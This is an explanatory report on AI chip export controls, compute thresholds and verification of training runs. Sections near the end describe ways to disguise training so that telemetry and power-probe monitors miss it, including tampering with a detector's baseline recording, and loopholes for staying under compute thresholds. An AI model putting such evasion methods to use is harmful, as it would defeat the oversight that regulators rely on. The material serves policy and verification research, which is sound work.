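Even a rule that every country accepted would be weak if offenders could easily bypass the point of enforcement. The largest test so far is the US effort, since October 2022, to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. Chinese companies have had three ways around the controls: smuggling chips, renting them in other countries, and using chips made in China.

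### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Manufacturers could therefore avoid the licence requirement by slowing a chip's connections. BIS ended this a year later by removing connection speed from the criteria, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. The revised rule also limited performance relative to a chip's size, since buyers could otherwise combine many small chips, and covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI processor with data, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High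 Bandwidth) Memory*.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies and small orders (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would neither keep nor enforce the rule.

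The US government then began to allow some chip sales to China. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025), President Trump said in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would pay the United States 15% of their revenue from high-end chips sold to China in exchange for export approvals. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. This opened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer, remained off limits.

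*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the many conditions attached to the H200 licences. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American customers. Exporters had to identify the users and prevent unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which let the government collect a 25% tariff. Some researchers estimated that Chinese companies could still buy just under a million H200s.

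Sales fell far short of that, partly because the Chinese government restricted imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they had to. In August, Nvidia said its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard. In November, it said it had stopped selling licensed H200s altogether, though it had made $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the previous quarter (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Low sales therefore don't prove that the American controls work, because China has been restricting the same chips.

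### Estimates of smuggled chips

The most careful count comes from C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade through public records. It found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

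The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the purchases and shipments together come to only about 500 chips. C4ADS thinks the real volume is almost certainly larger, because it reviewed government records from a short period and counted only chips that the documents named.

Estimates that try to include undocumented smuggling are far higher. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The estimate Tavenner cites, over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, is about 900 times the roughly 500 that C4ADS could document. These numbers are compatible, since C4ADS gives a minimum and the others are guesses at the total. Whether the policy is a great success or has a serious leak depends on where the true total falls in this range.

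Criminal cases suggest that the minimum is much too low. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Two billion dollars would buy about 65,000 chips at the universities' price, or fewer if the money also paid for servers. The allegations are unproven, and the charges may include chips that officials intercepted.

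In October 2026, Nvidia said that authorities and journalists had found only an insignificant amount of chip diversion, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had, Infobae reports. That assessment leaves out any smuggling that went undetected.

### The Megaspeed case

The biggest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to C4ADS, it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. That would buy about 150,000 chips at $30,000 each, but the total covers everything Megaspeed bought, whether or not it was diverted. The hardware could be in Southeast Asian data centres, where Chinese customers could use it without anyone smuggling it.

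The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers in June. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed when they published this timeline in mid-November 2026.

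On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them goods subject to American export controls, and officials will normally refuse it. The department based the decision on a significant risk of diversion, a lower standard than proof that it took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, which owns one of the six related companies, says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

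HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the US National Security Council, thinks the listing will achieve little. He points out that it omits a provision covering goods made outside the United States, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A separate rule from the same month requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and it may close much of this gap.

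Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House members behind closed doors on 1 December. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China but hadn't specifically said they were Nvidia's. In his prepared remarks, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

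Huang went further at a public Senate hearing on 3 December, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed the complicated chain of companies between Nvidia and the final customer. He told one senator that he first suspected diversion around 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*.

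Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling involving Megaspeed but was still investigating. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had stopped sales to Megaspeed after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections of shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

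Huang's personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive is a reason not to rely heavily on his account. House members also said that Teter had contradicted him in testimony on 2 December, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). His admission that smuggling happens is more credible than his doubts about Megaspeed because it goes against his company's interest, but neither shows how many chips reached China.

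### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use advanced American AI chips without smuggling them by renting them in a country such as Malaysia. As direct sales to China became harder, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of these chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has cited press reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

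BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

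TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's power. It multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
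|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

To see what a company could train with this much computing power, suppose it rents 758 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and keeps them busy 40% of the time:

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU AI Act's extra duties begin. The same chips would need almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut that time roughly in half, because an H100 processes them twice as fast. Either way, the threshold is low enough to catch a customer long before it could train a leading model. The threshold is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence.

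A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centres. Tang and Tran describe a discussion among experts at the Institute for Security and Technology, some of whom thought a threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch a job split across about ten clusters. Ten centres just under the limit could together perform 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than twice the European figure. The BIS rule tries to prevent this by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. It's less clear how a chip seller would discover that one customer had rented from ten unrelated companies. To catch such customers, cloud companies might have to compare records across accounts, which would affect ordinary users' privacy.

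### What data centres have to do

The rule depends heavily on private companies checking each other:

1. A foreign data centre finds out who owns or controls its customers.
2. The chip seller obtains the results of these checks and keeps them in case BIS asks for them.
3. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
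4. If the data centre later wants to give covered companies more computing power than the threshold allows, it needs a licence of its own, even if someone else imported the chips.

The checks also have to cover the customer's own clients, because a company in Dubai with no Chinese owner can still cause a problem if it trains models for a company in Beijing. This control does not exempt foreign data centres run by American companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as an online shop's ranking software, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

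Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS does not define "significant volume", though it probably includes anything above 12,000,000 TPP.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, and BIS can add more countries. A buyer with an American headquarters or parent is exempt if its supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the chips, their destination and their users. Legal 500's *BIS Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS is also pursuing import restrictions and other penalties against countries that evade the rule. The rule's success may therefore depend on how much those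 governments cooperate. It will also depend on BIS's staff, who must review every application, and CSET notes that the agency already has staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks.

The rule still leaves a large gap because its text covers exports and foreign data centres but not a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

### Doubts about the legal basis

US export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology sent to another country. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was a service and so fell outside its rules. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule unless the bill passes.

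BIS also claims that an existing rule already covered some rentals. Since 2023 it has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says this always included chips for a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement in October 2023 that it was concerned about rented computing and was still considering how to respond. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) took that statement to mean that the rules didn't yet cover rented computing.

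The new rule seems legally strongest where it restricts chip shipments, because BIS has long refused exports based on how a buyer will use them. It is more vulnerable where it limits what a foreign company may do with chips it already owns. A court could strike down the limits on use but keep those on shipments. The rule would then still stop new chips from reaching these data centres, but the data centres could use their existing chips to serve Chinese customers.

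### The bills before Congress

Congress could remove some of these doubts. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
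- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the United States would then impose the controls on foreign companies itself.

The Remote Access Security Act isn't on this list. The House has passed it, but it hasn't become law.

The defence bill hadn't passed either. The House approved its version by 219 votes to 206 in July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures have a good chance. But Nvidia's lobbying helped remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from last year's bill.

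The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. BIS could accept on-site audits or companies' sworn statements instead of trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expects the law to require only ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. In March, the US chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them but never put this in writing. He plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

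### How many chips Nvidia tracks

On 30 November, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software reports which chips a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

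The 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers are a small share of those in use. The H200 licences capped China's purchases at half of American purchases, and researchers estimated that China could buy almost a million chips. If they based that estimate on the cap, American customers were buying around two million chips of this class, 20 times as many as Fleet Intelligence covers. Smugglers also took more than four times as many chips as it covers into China in 2024 and 2025, if the estimate Tavenner cites is right.

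The software's coverage is also uneven. Until now customers could choose whether to use it, and a smuggler would be very unlikely to do so. Requiring foreign cloud companies to use it covers a riskier group, but resold servers could still end up with companies that Nvidia has never dealt with.

### Chinese chips and tools

Controls lose their effect if China can make good enough chips itself. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that Chinese factories would probably produce fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 that year. On that estimate, buying the full million H200s allowed under the licences would have more than tripled China's new supply.

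Quality is harder to compare. Tang and Tran report that the H200 is generally thought to have better software than Huawei's Ascend chips, work better in large clusters and do more computing per unit of electricity. The gap narrows when engineers carefully adapt their programs to Chinese hardware. A country with plenty of electricity and engineers can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only if its factories can produce enough.

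Those factories depend on tools that China still struggles to make. CSET found in 2025 data that Chinese toolmakers were gaining market share in machines that deposit, etch and clean the layers of a chip, but that lithography remained one of their weakest areas. China reportedly plans to build a few DUV lithography machines by the end of 2027, but these wouldn't replace imports soon. Eastland reports that ASML still expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so Chinese factories keep buying foreign machines that the controls allow.

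A chip factory can increase output without new machines if more of the chips on each silicon wafer work. For example, if a wafer holds 60 large AI chips and 20% of them work, the factory gets 12 usable chips. Raising this share, called the yield, to 40% would double output. Chinese manufacturers don't publish their yields for AI chips, so outsiders can easily misjudge how quickly production is growing.

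Investors are betting that Chinese chip designers will grow. Shares in Moore Threads, which designs graphics chips, rose about 500% when it went public in December 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The offering raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion). Such investment gives Chinese designers money to hire and build, but it doesn't show that they can get enough chips made. The November rule makes that harder by limiting their use of advanced foreign factories.

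### Whether the controls are worth having

Critics argue that buyers get around the controls and that the controls give China a reason to stop relying on American chips. Nvidia and AMD both say that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to replace those chips, and Huang has argued that they mainly help Huawei. Both companies would profit from looser rules, but independent researchers share part of the concern. Tang and Tran warn that each additional layer of monitoring can shorten the period of American companies' influence over China's AI industry. They also expect customers to switch between routes, so tighter limits on renting could increase smuggling.

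CSET's data offer some support for the critics' claim that the controls encourage substitutes. Chinese companies gained ground in tools for fabricating chips, which US controls concentrate on, and lost ground in tools for assembling, testing and packaging them. But China had made fabrication tools a priority before 2022, so it might have gained ground there anyway. The experience with the H200 also weakens the critics' case. When the United States loosened its controls, Beijing restricted imports and kept promoting Chinese chips, which suggests that selling China more chips wouldn't have made it give up on making its own.

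Supporters can argue that the controls make good chips harder to get in China, because nobody would pay a smuggler or rent chips abroad if equally good ones were cheap at home. Beijing also wouldn't have to discourage companies from buying foreign chips if the companies didn't want them. Epoch AI's finding that China has a small and falling share of the world's AI computing power fits this view too, though the figure leaves out rented chips and may miss smuggled ones.

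Whether the controls work depends on their purpose. They probably reduce the total computing available to Chinese companies and make it more expensive, which limits how many large models they can train and how many customers they can serve. These limits can matter a lot even if tens of thousands of chips reach China despite the controls.

The controls are much less able to prevent a single large training run. Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate for 2024 was 10,000 smuggled chips. That many H100s in one place could train a model past the European threshold in about a month, even at 40% of full speed. A treaty banning all such runs would therefore need far tighter control of chips than the United States has achieved.

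### Data that would settle the dispute

Researchers could start by comparing server prices inside and outside China. If a server costs $300,000 in Singapore and $450,000 in Shenzhen, the controls act like a 50% tax on Chinese buyers. A shrinking gap would mean that smuggling had become easier or that Chinese chips had become good enough to replace the server. To tell which, researchers would also need to know how many chips Chinese factories produce and how well those chips perform in large clusters.

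A random audit could replace much of the guesswork about smuggling. If BIS had a complete list of exported chips, it could pick 1,000 at random and try to locate each one. If 50 were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%, a far narrower range than any current estimate. Some missing chips would turn out to be broken or in storage, so inspectors would have to follow up on them. The new monthly reports could supply part of the list, but they cover American-owned buyers, which are probably the least likely to smuggle.

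If the remote-access rule works, Chinese companies should rent less computing power in Southeast Asia after the February deadline. Researchers could then check whether those companies buy more Chinese chips, pay more for smuggled ones, move their work to data centres in the United States, or train fewer large models.

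## Can a technical control tell a forbidden use from a permitted one?

Knowing where a chip is and who rents it isn't enough to tell whether its user is breaking a rule. Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips in Frankfurt for a month. It might be training a new model, or using an existing one to answer patients' questions. Counters on the chips could record the number of operations, and a location check could confirm that the chips stayed in Germany. The data centre's operator would also know the customer's name, how the chips were linked and how their power use rose and fell. But only the company running the question service would see a patient ask about a medicine and get a dangerous answer.

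Each of these parties can therefore enforce a different kind of rule. A licensing authority could use the chips to enforce a ban on computing in a certain country or, once reliable meters exist, a limit on the number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that chips could report how many others they are connected to. A data-centre operator could turn away certain customers and report large training runs, provided it can tell training from other work. Only someone who can read the AI's answers could enforce a rule about medical advice.

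### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The EU AI Act treats the amount of computing used to train a model as a stand-in for what the model can do. Under Article 51 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". Technology's Legal Edge explains that a provider can contest this presumption with evidence of what the model can actually do. The Commission can also designate models itself.

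A regulator could test finished models instead, but tests only find the dangers that testers think to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer compute thresholds, and also notes that a regulator can act on a count of operations before anyone has built a dangerous model.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by the same factor every year, then

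compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of this factor that range from 3 to 60. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would later need:

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

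Even the slowest rate makes a large practical difference. The 758 H100s at the new American limit on remote access would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, but about six weeks to perform 1.1 × 10²⁴.

Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which makes it 16 times as large after two years. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses models with capabilities that once worried regulators and covers models that are far from the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months.

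A regulator should raise the threshold to supervise only the most advanced developers, but lower it to catch every model above a certain level of danger. For the first purpose, one group of researchers has recommended 10²⁶.

Supporters of thresholds reply that governments can reset them. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly, use a broad set of capability tests, and lower the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one's results with less compute. This can be slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but two months later Bertuzzi reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

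The most capable models still need the most compute. When someone publishes a more efficient training method, the companies with the biggest clusters can use it too, and get more out of it. A compute threshold can therefore identify the developers likely to reach a new capability first, but it can't keep that capability rare, because the number of people who can afford to reproduce it grows every year.

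Researchers disagree widely about where to set a binding limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify a ceiling for training, and the ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

### Ways to stay under a threshold

A developer can also get a capable model without doing much countable training. Ansari describes four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

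- A developer can fine-tune an existing model, meaning that it continues the training for a short time on new data.
- It can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation.
- It can train a model just below the threshold and then add parameters to it.
- It can let the finished model compute for longer on each question, so that part of the work moves from training to inference, the use of a trained model.

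The last problem is the hardest to fix by adjusting a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the European and American thresholds both base duties on training compute and do not cover inference. A regulator could count inference too, but then a popular homework helper might use more compute than a dangerous research project.

A developer could also avoid attention by splitting one training run among many small clusters. Developers have already trained modest models this way. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train a very large model on them. If that didn't work, governments could monitor smaller clusters too, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic between sites, or leave the search to intelligence agencies.

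Monitoring smaller clusters would make evasion more cumbersome. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would license or monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Someone who needed 10,000 chips would have to run at least 625 separate clusters to stay within that limit, compared with ten if the limit were 1,000 chips. But a university department could house 16 H100s, so inspectors would also have to deal with thousands of owners who were breaking no rules.

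### Checking a training run from its records

Thresholds currently depend on developers' own figures. One way to check these is to make developers keep records that an inspector can test. Ansari describes a method called proof-of-learning and a version of it for regulators, which would work roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and notes which data it used next.
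2. Software on the chips calculates a hash of each checkpoint and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The developer then can't change the checkpoint later without the inspector noticing.
3. The inspector picks some segments of the run at random and repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next.
4. If the result is close enough to the developer's next checkpoint, the segment is probably genuine.

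The inspector can only ask for a close match, since the same training on different chips can give slightly different numbers. A dishonest developer might exploit this tolerance or invent records that happen to be reproducible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes further conditions, such as requiring that the declared code have the structure of ordinary training and that the developer be unable to present segments from different runs as a single run.

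Random checks save a lot of work. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 60 random segments has less than a 5% chance of missing every false one (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). But those 60 segments are 6% of the run. If the run took 10²⁵ operations, the inspector would need 6 × 10²³, which is still a lot of computing.

The inspector also needs the checkpoints, the data and the code, which developers treat as trade secrets and governments may treat as military secrets. Yonadav Shavit, who proposed the version for regulators, suggests that both sides agree on a neutral cluster and run the checks there. In principle they could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, but Shavit considers these too inefficient for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026)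 measures the overhead of cryptographic proofs for inference, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, all far smaller workloads than a frontier training run.

Records also have a more basic limit, because they cover only the runs a developer admits to. An inspector who suspects secret training has to look for signs of it in the chips' activity.

### Recognising training that nobody declared

Training produces a different pattern of chip activity and power use from inference. To answer a question, a model passes data through its layers in one direction. Training adds a second pass in the opposite direction, which takes about twice as many operations as the first, and then updates the weights. The speed of the update depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the processor does less work and briefly draws less power.

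According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors can't rely on more precise numbers to recognise training, because some developers now train with low-precision ones.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether an operator could disguise training. Three groups of researchers have since tested this.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to classify a chip's work from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, each taken once a second. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the program to catch them. The program was right 98.2% of the time across nine types of chip. Against the hardest disguises, which it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

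These readings work well for a cloud company checking on its customers, because the company controls the software that reports the readings. They are less reliable for a regulator checking on the company itself, because the company could send false readings or replay old ones. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips provide little data that an inspector can trust if the owner is hostile.

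A probe on the power cable can monitor a chip's activity without relying on the owner's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen.

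Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training. The best one mixed ordinary inference with occasional small updates to an add-on containing only a few of the model's parameters. The program detected this between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%. At the upper end, a cheat would need more than three times as many chips to finish on time. The best disguise would probably be more useful for adapting an existing model than for training a new one, since it leaves most of the parameters unchanged.

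In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded what permitted work looks like on an H200 GPU and flagged anything that looked different, so he didn't have to guess how someone might disguise training. This caught at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including samples with five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes in which he hid training among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds.

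But the method fails badly if the operator interferes with the first recording. Kimpson sets the alarm level from about 28 minutes of permitted work. When he added 90 seconds of training to those samples, the system stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It also raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong. Testing the system on ordinary training wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the system still detected it.

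This evidence is much better than what existed a year ago, but it comes from small experiments. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and so did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million parameters. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who studies the detector and then adjusts the disguise. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, and an inspector would need to attach probes to them and make sure there was no tampering.

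False alarms would also add up. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. An inspector could ignore most of them by responding only when many chips triggered alarms at the same time, since a large training run has to use many chips.

Alarms about small jobs are harder to filter. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are secret training. The program would probably catch all ten but also flag about 300 innocent jobs, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

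Even a perfect detector would only show that someone is training a model. A company that trains a model to design medicines and one that trains a model to design poisons could use the same code on the same number of chips. A total ban on large training runs would be easier to enforce with such a detector than a rule that permits some of them.

### When anyone can download the weights

A limit on training has to work before a developer publishes the model. Suppose the model has 1.05 trillion parameters and stores each one in a single byte. The file is then about 1 TB, which is also Barnett's figure for the best open-weight models. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, a download takes

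1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds

or about 2.3 hours. Eight H200s have just enough memory to hold the file. A government that wanted to stop people from using the model would therefore have to watch far smaller clusters than those used for training. The developer could delete its own copy, but it couldn't prove to another country that no other copies exist.

European law still puts duties on the publisher. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that providers of open-source models have fewer obligations than others unless their model poses a systemic risk. Some open-weight models are large enough to lose this exemption. Austria's regulator says training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. The Commission could require the publisher of such a model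 to test it and report serious incidents, but it couldn't make someone who had already downloaded the model keep its safeguards.

How much this weakens other controls depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A longer gap gives society more time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone. As a rough estimate based on efficiency gains alone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model once training becomes ten times as efficient. That would take about two years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, but less than seven months if it improves 60-fold. The real gap could be shorter, because the developer may also buy more chips or train on the outputs of the leader's model.

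### What a host can see

Hosted access is the control closest to actual use, because the host can read requests and answers. It also lets the developer choose its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic limit where people can use their models, and Anthropic also considers who owns a company. These restrictions are easier to change than a chip, but customers can evade them with a VPN, a foreign subsidiary or a reseller.

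Reading a request doesn't always reveal its purpose. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both people who want to fix the flaws and people who want to exploit them. Anthropic limited the model to partners it had selected and vetted, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. The company is using the customer's identity as a stand-in for their purpose. This probably works better than guessing from the text, but it shuts out honest people who can't get vetted, and it fails if a trusted partner has a dishonest employee.

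Copying a model is especially hard to detect. In 2026, developers complained that rivals had collected their models' answers on a large scale and used them to train imitations. Each question can look ordinary and no single answer is harmful, so a rule about individual answers doesn't help. If someone spreads a million questions over 1,000 accounts and 30 days, each account sends only about 33 a day. The host has to notice that the accounts share a payment method, an internet address or a pattern of topics.

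Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A host usually can't tell from an image whether the person in it agreed, so it may be unable to distinguish a legal request from an identical illegal one.

The law deals with this by judging the provider's precautions. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general image tool falls under the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and looking for abuse. William Fry thinks a provider would struggle to satisfy the test with contract terms alone. A host can use all of these safeguards, but someone who publishes weights can't filter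 the images that other people make on their own computers.

Governments can supervise a host without reading every conversation. On 29 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Some questions were about how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission can fine a company for misleading answers, but it still relies on the host to notice most misuse.

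### Has policy outgrown hardware?

In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that AI technology has outgrown policies based on hardware. Its reasons were that smuggling makes export controls hard to enforce, developers increasingly improve models without adding raw computing power, and countries now compete over how widely they use AI as well as over who has the best model.

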